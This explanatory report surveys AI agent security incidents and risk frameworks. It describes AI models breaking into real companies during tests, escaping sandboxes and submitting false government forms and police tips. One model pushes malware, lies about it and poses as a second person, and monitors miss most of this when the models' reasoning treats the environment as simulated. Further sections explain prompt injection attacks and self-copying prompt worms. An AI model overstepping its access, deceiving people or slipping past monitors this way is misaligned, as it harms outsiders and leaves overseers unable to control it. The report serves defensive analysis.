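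The last case involved an unreleased research model. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses looking for it. It broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a program for controlling the machine remotely. When it recognised the name of a real company, it labelled the system out of bounds and stopped.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to investigate.

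### Meta and Google

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. According to a CNN report quoted by Willison, a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* repeats a report in The Information that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full retrospective. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which the agent got onto the internet on its own through a previously unknown flaw.

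Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) says that Gemini guessed a password in one run and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. According to Google, the model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) notes that it reportedly took no information. Google did not consider this misalignment, meaning a fault in what the model was trying to do.

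Gemini's restraint is encouraging, but the evidence for it is Google's own summary. Google had known about the break-ins since July and confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. It told the newspaper that the break-ins hadn't warranted disclosure because Gemini did no harm and stopped immediately. Anthropic gave its own first account before finishing its analysis, and changed its mind about the cause within six weeks.

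### Discounted evidence, recklessness and concealment

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic said this led them to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew this account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their written reasoning.

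Anthropic identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly made that judgment about only 1% of them during the incident.

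Recognising the danger also made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. The researchers restarted it from the point where it was about to commit to the plan and added realistic details to what it saw. In 88% of runs, up from 11%, it then said that the target might be real, but it went out of bounds about as often as before. Telling it bluntly that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

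Reminders quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message telling it to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the message. This suggests that an instruction given at the start of a long task, such as Lemkin's freeze, is a weak safeguard unless something repeats or enforces it.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. In the original run, it almost never checked whether it had permission. More evidence that the company was real had no effect. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and the remaining access was mostly to read pages. A direct instruction from the operator cut the share to zero.

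The research model's decision to stop now looks lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. In July, Anthropic had taken this model's behaviour as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond better.

These experiments are limited because each restarted run began with a transcript in which the model had already been behaving badly, which may have encouraged it to continue, and because other models graded most of the results. Using tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity, Anthropic also found signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but the company treats these as weak evidence. The comparisons between altered and unaltered runs are more convincing, because any error in the grading should affect both.

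Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that a model tried to hide what it did, worked with other agents or pursued a goal of its own. That finding does not apply to Mythos 5 in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model in late July. According to its report, as quoted by Willison, the agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's open-source project and created a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for it. When someone warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned the timing of the second account's reply to make it look independent.

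AISI said that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm. It counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 runs of its exercises, most of them by Mythos 5 and a few by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's assessment does not cover this incident, which the company plans to examine separately.

### What the system cards had said

Anthropic says its earlier system cards described milder forms of both faults. Claude Mythos Preview had searched running programs for users' credentials. Claude Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical, then talked itself into doing it in a simulated business. The system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported that the model was sometimes too eager when coding or using a computer. In one case, it had no GitHub login and used an access token it had found, knowing that the token belonged to someone else. Anthropic did not think these problems were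 serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

The formal risk ratings were also low. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed with the same rating for Opus 4.6. Both ratings concerned catastrophes, so the break-ins don't contradict them, but the ratings are little guide to smaller harms, such as an agent deleting a stranger's account.

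METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then an early version of the model had already broken into an outsider's system, which Anthropic did not discover until August. That version was unfinished and ran without its usual filters, so METR's conclusion about the released model may still be right. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched the records, as it was for Amazon's metadata service before 2019.

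Anthropic says the incidents "changed our view of how severe the consequences" of known faults can be, but it does not think they revealed a new kind of misalignment. The habits behind the incidents had been publicly documented for more than a year. The company's tests before release failed to show how far the models would go, because none of them combined conflicting signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A reader of the system cards could reasonably have expected an agent in that position to overstep its limits. It would have been much harder to predict that an agent would publish malware on PyPI, or that the test environment would allow it.

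### Overreach outside hacking exercises

In September, Anthropic thought this kind of behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. Its next disclosure, in October, covered less dramatic actions in a wider range of settings. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that agents filled out visa applications on the State Department's website and sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia's police. The newspaper's sources said there were 20 applications, all incomplete, and that nobody processed them.

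In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model similarly did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a website and excused it because the site was simulated. For example, it guessed card numbers and entered invented personal details in application forms. The sites really were simulated, so nobody was harmed. Anthropic suspects that so much training on simulated websites may make its models more likely to assume a site is simulated when they are unsure.

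Anthropic also built two simulated tests after the break-ins. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. The other gave a model ordinary software and data tasks that it could not finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
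| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise, both did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, versions of which carried out two of the real break-ins. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, but by the company's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often. The models rank so differently on the two tests that a single score for overreach would mean little.

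The percentages are poor estimates of how often overreach happens in real use. In the hacking exercise, an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did severe harm only after correctly saying that the environment was fake. The sandbox results are still useful because they show that models will go out of bounds without being told to attack.

### The models' conduct or the access people gave them

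Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The day after the July disclosure, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos also blamed the test environments. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he drew the same lessons from the disclosure as from OpenAI's case, which he had described as more about containment than about an attacker.

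Irregular's own account did little to clarify what had gone wrong. In an unsigned post, the company said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three incompatible explanations in the post for why a fictional company shared a real one's domain name. Irregular also didn't say how many incidents there had been.

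The argument that the environment was to blame is strongest for the early Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times and couldn't. A working exit might also have helped the research model. When Anthropic told that model it could end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it ended the task in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

Isolation explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, and Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Someone hired to test a company's defences also has internet access, and is expected to notice when a target belongs to somebody else. Anthropic has accepted both explanations. TechSpot quotes it as describing a "failure of operational security" and admitting that its models are not "perfectly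 aligned".

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model on them only if it accepted failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and penalised unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic released the second version, and now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's overreach.

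In a security test, restricting the agent's access is more dependable than trying to correct its behaviour, because an isolated environment protects outsiders however the model behaves. At work, an agent often needs live systems to be useful. Its owner can keep it away from some of them, as Replit now does with live databases, but has to rely on the agent's conduct or a monitor for the rest.

Monitors would have caught some of these actions. Anthropic tested the automated reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode on three of the incidents, and it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages,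 actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

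## Published rules and scores for spotting dangerous combinations

Replit's agent deleted a live database because it ignored an instruction and also had permission to change the data. Neither would have done much harm alone, and the same was true of most of the earlier cases. Since June 2025, several people and organisations have published methods for spotting such combinations in agents. Simon Willison and Meta offer short rules that a developer can apply by asking three questions. OWASP offers a formula that raises a flaw's severity score according to what the agent can do.

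### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (16 June 2025), Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving an agent all three of "access to your private data", "exposure to untrusted content" and "the ability to externally communicate" in a way that could be used to steal the data. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker could show the model.

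The reasoning starts from the weakness David C described, that a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. A stranger who plants an instruction can therefore use whatever abilities the agent has. If the agent can read private data and send information out, the stranger can instruct it to read the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, because the stranger then has no way to give the instruction, no data to steal or no way to receive the data.

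Willison doubts that filters can do the same job. Companies sell "guardrail" products that they say catch 95% of attacks, but he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways and needs only one to work.

Willison's post lists 17 products and features where this kind of attack had worked, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in the weeks before he wrote. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave and leaving the other two conditions in place. Willison was more worried about people who combine tools themselves, for example through MCP, because the makers of the separate tools can't protect them. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues filed by strangers, look inside private projects, and propose public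 changes containing what it had found there.

The rule is easy to remember but can be hard to apply, because an agent can leak data just by loading an image or displaying a link. Willison calls the possible ways to leak data "almost limitless". Microsoft had allowed Copilot to load images only from approved sites, so a reviewer could easily have missed that data could still leak through Teams and Bing. The rule also doesn't help rank agents by risk, because almost any assistant that reads its user's email and browses the web meets all three conditions.

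### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Meta defines three properties:

- **A:** the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- **B:** the agent "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **C:** the agent "can change state or communicate externally".

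Changing state means altering something, such as a file or a hotel booking. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

Meta illustrates the choice with an imaginary email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, remove B by running it somewhere with no real data, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted people or making it wait for the user to check each draft. Ignoring strangers' messages would make the assistant much less useful, and without a real inbox it could hardly do its job,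 so most developers would probably restrict sending.

Meta suggests that a travel assistant refuse to visit web addresses it has constructed itself. This would probably have stopped the image leaks from Copilot, in which the model wrote private data into an address. An agent may also change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

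The rule is weakest where it relies on human approval. Meta accepts a person's confirmation as a way to restrict C, but acknowledges that the person may approve blindly. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved blindly, so an agent with all three properties and an approval prompt may be little safer than one without the prompt.

Much also depends on what counts as a session. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, meaning the model can no longer see the earlier text. But some agents keep notes between sessions, and a note could carry a stranger's instruction into a session meant to contain only trusted text. Meta doesn't say whether saving such a note counts as changing state.

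### Willison's response and correction

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule two days later. He wrote that the trifecta covered only data theft, while planted instructions could also make an agent do "even nastier" things with its tools. Meta's rule filled that gap by including changes of state. He thought there was a strong case that the rule was the best practical advice available, since no defence against prompt injection was dependable.

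His evidence on those defences came from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees what happened and tries again. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. In a competition with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 people found ways past all 12.

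The paper predates the Anthropic models that resisted every attack in auto mode, so it can't show how well they would resist an attacker who kept adapting.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of its rule as three overlapping circles, marked "Danger" where all three meet and "Safe" wherever only two do. Willison, posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even if it has no private data. For example, a planted instruction could make it post abuse on a public forum. Willison saw no neat fix, because an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

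### How OWASP scores a flaw in an agent

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) produces a score from 0 to 10. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Huang leads the project with Michael Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Bhavya Gupta and Tim Marple.

OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier" for ordinary flaws. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 in a program that only produces reports. The same flaw becomes critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor.

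An analyst starts with the flaw's base score under CVSS 4.0, then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and adds up the ten scores. The table shows what earns a full point on each factor and the scores from one of OWASP's worked examples.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
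| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems | 0 |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from plain-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | Bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves very differently from run to run, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
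| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |
| **Factor sum** | | **6.5** |

The score then comes from two formulas:

AARS = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) × mitigation factor

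The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount the agent adds to the CVSS score. The factors determine how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 is added. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. The defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor.

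In the worked example, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually shifts its goal, so that it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any alarm. The attack is difficult and does limited damage, so the CVSS base score is only 2.1, or low. The rest of the calculation is:

- AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, or high

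OWASP treats a jump like this as a sign that the agent is the main source of risk, and recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than concentrating on the underlying flaw. This is sensible for many of the cases in earlier sections, such as the editors in which an agent could change settings that were harmless when only a programmer could change them.

### Criticisms of the AIVSS formula

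A single debatable judgement can change the severity rating. In the worked example, OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the assistant's goal shifts during the conversations. But OWASP's rubric gives a full point only to agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its instructions or settings gets half a point. With half a point, the assistant's final score would be 6.7, which is medium. OWASP tells users to ignore small differences within a severity band but to act on differences that cross between bands, as this one does.

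The starting score is also subjective. Schneier (2023), in *Inconsistencies in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, quotes a study in which 59 people rescored vulnerabilities, and 68% of the participants gave different severity ratings than before. An analyst using AIVSS makes the same CVSS judgements and ten additional judgements.

Some of those judgements overlap. OWASP tells analysts to include in the CVSS score the harm to every system the agent could reach through its tools, then asks them to score the tools again as a factor. Microsoft's score for the Excel flaw seems to already include what Copilot's agent could do. An analyst who started from a score like that and added the ten factors would count the agent twice.

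The formula also raises low scores more than high ones. That is useful for finding harmless-looking flaws that agents make dangerous, but it makes almost every flaw look dangerous. With the factors from the worked example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would score 6.3, and any flaw that started at about 2 or more would be rated high or critical. OWASP's ten worked examples start between 2.1 and 9.4, and all end up high or critical. High scores are expected there because the examples illustrate serious risks, but a company with hundreds of flaws would still need a way to choose among them. It would have to rely on analysts to give low factor scores where the agent's abilities don't help an attacker.

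Adding the factors together also fits poorly with the idea of a dangerous combination. Under the trifecta, an agent that loses its only way to send data out can no longer leak it. Under AIVSS, removing one factor would take less than 0.8 points off the score of a flaw that started at 2.1. The analyst could also record a strong defence, but that would remove only a third of the score. *KYA* (2026), a paper about a system for controlling agents, uses a similar sum but adds a multiplier for interactions between factors.

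Revising the formula can change a score as much as a new danger can. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, appeared in August but used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averaged the CVSS score with the factor total. In one scenario, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor total of 4 scored 6.3, or medium. The same numbers give 9.3, or critical, in version 0.8, although the two versions' factors differ slightly. The analysis also had to add its own rules for assigning the factors.

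OWASP acknowledges that the scores rest on "inherent qualitative judgments", and it calls the lowest mitigation value provisional until organisations report how well their defences work. It is also working on a decision tree to complement the score and help organisations decide what to do about a flaw.

### Bounty decisions and rankings

When a company pays for a bug report or closes it as intended behaviour, it is judging what its product can do at that time. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, explains how Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, separates reports about AI. If planted instructions make a customer service chatbot look up someone else's order, the chatbot has leaked private data, so Intigriti treats this as a security flaw and scores it with CVSS. If someone persuades a chatbot to write something hateful, CVSS doesn't fit, because no data has leaked and no tool has done anything it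 shouldn't. Barlow recommends that each company decide in advance which outputs would harm it most and pay for reports according to that list. Intigriti sells help with writing such lists, but the distinction is useful even without one.

The distinction also explains how adding an agent can change the value of a report even when the trick behind it stays the same. Text that makes a chatbot give a silly answer is at most a content problem. Once the chatbot can look up orders, similar text can expose customers' data, which is a security flaw. Overreach is harder to classify. Barlow lists "unsafe tool use" among the problems that don't map neatly onto CVSS, yet an agent that deletes a database plainly damages its integrity and availability, both of which CVSS measures.

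Among the earlier cases, Google's reversal on its API keys is the clearest dated example of a company changing its assessment of a risk. Companies can also disagree with each other, as the makers of AI code editors did over which attacks deserved a CVE. The public record of such decisions is incomplete because they often become known only when a researcher publishes the correspondence. Rankings are easier to follow. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OWASP had moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third in its list of risks for language models. The term roughly means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. The move suggests that security specialists now take this problem more seriously, though a risk can also rise in the ranking because others have fallen.

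### Which cases each method covers

Willison, Meta and OWASP wrote their methods for AI agents, so the methods don't apply to the Capital One breach, forgotten domain records or Google's API keys, where the harm didn't depend on a model taking actions. The table shows how the methods apply to the other cases.

| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot leaks email or documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
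| Excel flaw makes Copilot send data out | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Editor leaks a file through a schema | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editor runs an attacker's program | Only if the program steals data | Yes | Yes |
| Agent installs a package with an invented name | No | No | Partly |
| Agent overreaches without an attacker | No | No | Partly |

The trifecta fits the Copilot leaks best. Willison had already seen EchoLeak when he wrote the rule, so that attack doesn't test it, but SearchLeak and ReLeak came a year or more later and combined the same three conditions. The Excel flaw is a less certain match because Microsoft hasn't said whether the attack used planted instructions.

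Neither rule covers package names that a model invents, because nobody has to plant any text, and Meta says its rule isn't enough to prevent problems such as hallucinations. OWASP's category for risks from the software an agent depends on uses the example of an attacker changing a genuine library. That vulnerability scores 9.3 before the agent is taken into account, and the agent adds only 0.4.

Willison's rule doesn't cover overreach without an attacker, since it concerns only theft through planted instructions. Meta excludes "agent mistakes" and "excessive privileges" from its rule, which it recommends as a supplement to giving agents as few permissions as possible. OWASP does describe overreach. In one scenario, an agent misreads an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the machine's root directory. In another, a trading agent misunderstands a prompt, makes unauthorised trades and ignores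 commands to stop. But OWASP doesn't score overreach without an attacker in any of its worked examples. Its formula would be awkward to apply to a case like Replit's, where nobody attacked the agent, because a CVSS score starts from what an attacker needs to exploit a flaw.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) comes closer to the problem in that case, warning that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Replit's agent was in that position. The paper advises checking an agent's authority but doesn't provide a test for dangerous combinations, and it leaves the company to define what the agent may do.

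The break-ins by Anthropic's models also bear on Willison's objection to the word "safe". Meta gives the example of an agent that lacks property B because it runs in a test environment, where Meta expects planted instructions to have "no meaningful impact". Anthropic's models were also working in test environments when they broke into strangers' systems. Nobody had planted instructions, so Meta's rule was never meant to prevent these break-ins. But an agent can acquire the missing property during a session, so a developer who counts its properties only at the start may be wrong by the end.

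## Past predictions, exploitation statistics and false alarms

Willison, Meta and OWASP wrote their methods after seeing many of the attacks the methods describe, so fitting those attacks is weak evidence that the methods can predict new ones. Predictions made before agents were common are a better test. Several people published such predictions about prompt injection in 2022 and 2023, and enough has happened since to score most of them.

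### What Willison predicted

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a text containing an instruction to write something else, and the model followed that instruction. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem and compared it to SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, in which developers would send instructions and data to the model separately.

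Four days later, Willison (2022) was less hopeful. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He expected even a defence that worked 99% of the time to fail eventually. He also thought developers would have to start their defences again with every new model, since it might interpret text in unexpected ways.

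The harm at that time was slight. A recruitment startup had just released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people quickly got it to threaten the president and accuse a senator of being a serial killer. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot could only post text.

The following April, Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, argued that tools would turn the problem "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". He gave three main examples:

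- An email could tell an assistant to forward its user's messages to a stranger and then delete the evidence.
- Hidden text on a shop's website could make an AI search engine recommend its products.
- An email read through one ChatGPT plugin could make the model fetch private records through another plugin and put them in a link.

The last example worried him most, because the number of possible plugin combinations was growing fast. He advised developers to show users each risky action before the assistant took it. He expected this to stop only the more obvious attacks, since an attacker could still trick the user into clicking a link.

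### What Greshake and colleagues predicted

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where a model will find it. They built a mock assistant that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. Its tools returned prepared content and could not contact real systems.

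Planted text made this assistant forward that text to the user's contacts and fetch new instructions from the attacker's mock server. It also made the assistant save part of the attack in its notes, and that part took effect again when the user opened the notes in a later session.

The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, using web pages stored on their own computer to avoid affecting real users. Bing Chat got a user to give their name, offered a fake gift card, summarised search results incorrectly and refused to use The New York Times as a source. Planted text could also influence GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, but it was much less effective in larger programs.

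The researchers demonstrated these attacks but did not measure their success rate. They reported that many worked on the first attempt, without careful wording.

They drew up a list of likely harms from these tests: data theft, fraud, break-ins, malware, manipulated answers and loss of service. They also wrote that it was conceivable to map "all known cybersecurity threats" onto applications built on language models. Their specific claims are more informative, because a forecast that broad can hardly be wrong. For example, they named Microsoft 365 Copilot as a product that was starting to process messages automatically, although they could not test it because they had no access. The EchoLeak attack on that product became public about two years later.

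### How the predictions turned out

When researchers demonstrate an attack on a real product, they confirm a technical prediction without showing that criminals will use the attack or that anyone will lose much. The table therefore notes what was known about victims.

| Prediction | Made by | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence will stop every attack | Willison, 2022 | Still true |
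| An email can make an assistant give away private data | Willison and Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers did this to Microsoft 365 Copilot several times, with no known victims |
| Combining tools will create new leaks | Willison, 2023 | Copilot leaked data through Teams and Bing, again with no known victims |
| Planted text can take advantage of coding tools | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Marzouk made several AI code editors run an attacker's program; reports of the work mentioned no victims |
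| Planted text can spread from one assistant to another | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Seen only in tests |

Willison's prediction about defences has held up best. By April 2023 he had given up on his original fix, adding a note that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current models. In December 2025 OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was launching defences for its own browser agent at the time, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. In that post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI also accepted that an agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it does more for its user, which was Willison's argument about tools.

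He was less accurate about new models, which have generally been harder to mislead than the ones they replaced. Companies now train each model on attacks that worked against earlier ones, so they do not have to start again each time. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as before on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. That test may not predict how well a model resists text planted in emails and web pages, and developers still have to check each new model in their own products.

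Asking for confirmation has worked less well than Willison hoped. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

In one test, GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to change prices and cancel other customers' orders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. This is a small example of the harm that tools make possible, since the Twitter bot of 2022 could not have done anything similar however much someone misled it.

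Overall, the technical predictions were good. Willison and Greshake et al. identified tools as the missing condition and described the likely attacks about two years before the first serious demonstration on Copilot, though the first plugins and email assistants already existed when they wrote. They gave no dates or probabilities, so we cannot tell whether real losses have been slower to appear than they expected. Because they were writing about attackers, their warnings did not cover overreach, which caused the deletion of Replit's database and the break-ins during security tests.

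### Self-spreading prompts as a possible false alarm

The prediction that planted text would spread by itself has attracted a lot of attention and, so far, produced no known harm. The best-known study, from 2024, is called Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help.)

A self-spreading prompt contains an instruction to copy the whole prompt into whatever the assistant writes next. An assistant that saves incoming mail and searches it when drafting replies may retrieve the attacker's message, copy it into a reply and so deliver it to the recipient's assistant. The attacker can also add an instruction for each assistant to include private information in its reply.

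*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises how the Morris II researchers tested their worm. They used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails became public. In one set-up, about one in five messages generated by an assistant compromised another assistant. According to the paper, the study showed that such a worm was feasible, but nobody had observed one on public email systems.

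OpenAI found the same behaviour in its own models in June 2026 and disclosed it on 25 September. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the company saw no effects outside simulated tools. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes three of the examples. In the simplest, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply carried the instructions to its recipient. In another, a false system warning in a dataset led the model to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. The third began with a chain of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, that gradually drew the model away from its task.

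*OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had published the finding because the type of attack was new, and that it had seen the attack in weaker models. Neither point is entirely convincing, because Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated an assistant spreading planted text in 2023, and CBINEWS reports that the Slack example worked on GPT-5.5, though the other two examples used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

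OpenAI now includes self-copying attacks in the training of future models. If this works, the predicted worm may never appear, and it will be hard to tell whether the warnings were wrong or people acted on them in time.

Too few people may also have assistants that read and answer email without approval. A worm dies out if most of its copies reach people who don't use one. Miessler made this argument in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* in August 2026. He suggested that attackers might already be collecting addresses and waiting for more people to connect agents to their email, and he thought conditions could be right by late 2026 or early 2027. His evidence that attackers are waiting is thin, but his forecast is more useful than most because he gives a rough date and states what must change first.

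Another warning is about AI models that copy themselves, rather than prompts that do. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could install themselves on cheap devices such as television boxes. One small model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Larger models could combine all the steps, but small models still made mistakes when they tried. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Because this forecast has a date, it can soon be proved wrong, unlike a warning that a worm "could" appear.

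For now, self-spreading prompts are better described as an unfulfilled warning than a false alarm. Invented package names are similar, with repeated demonstrations but little confirmed harm.

### Features that stayed harmless

The Capital One breach, the Google keys and the Copilot leaks are well documented because something went wrong. People rarely write long investigations of features that engineers connected to something new without trouble. A collection of documented cases therefore suffers from selection bias, meaning that the way people chose the cases distorts what they seem to show.

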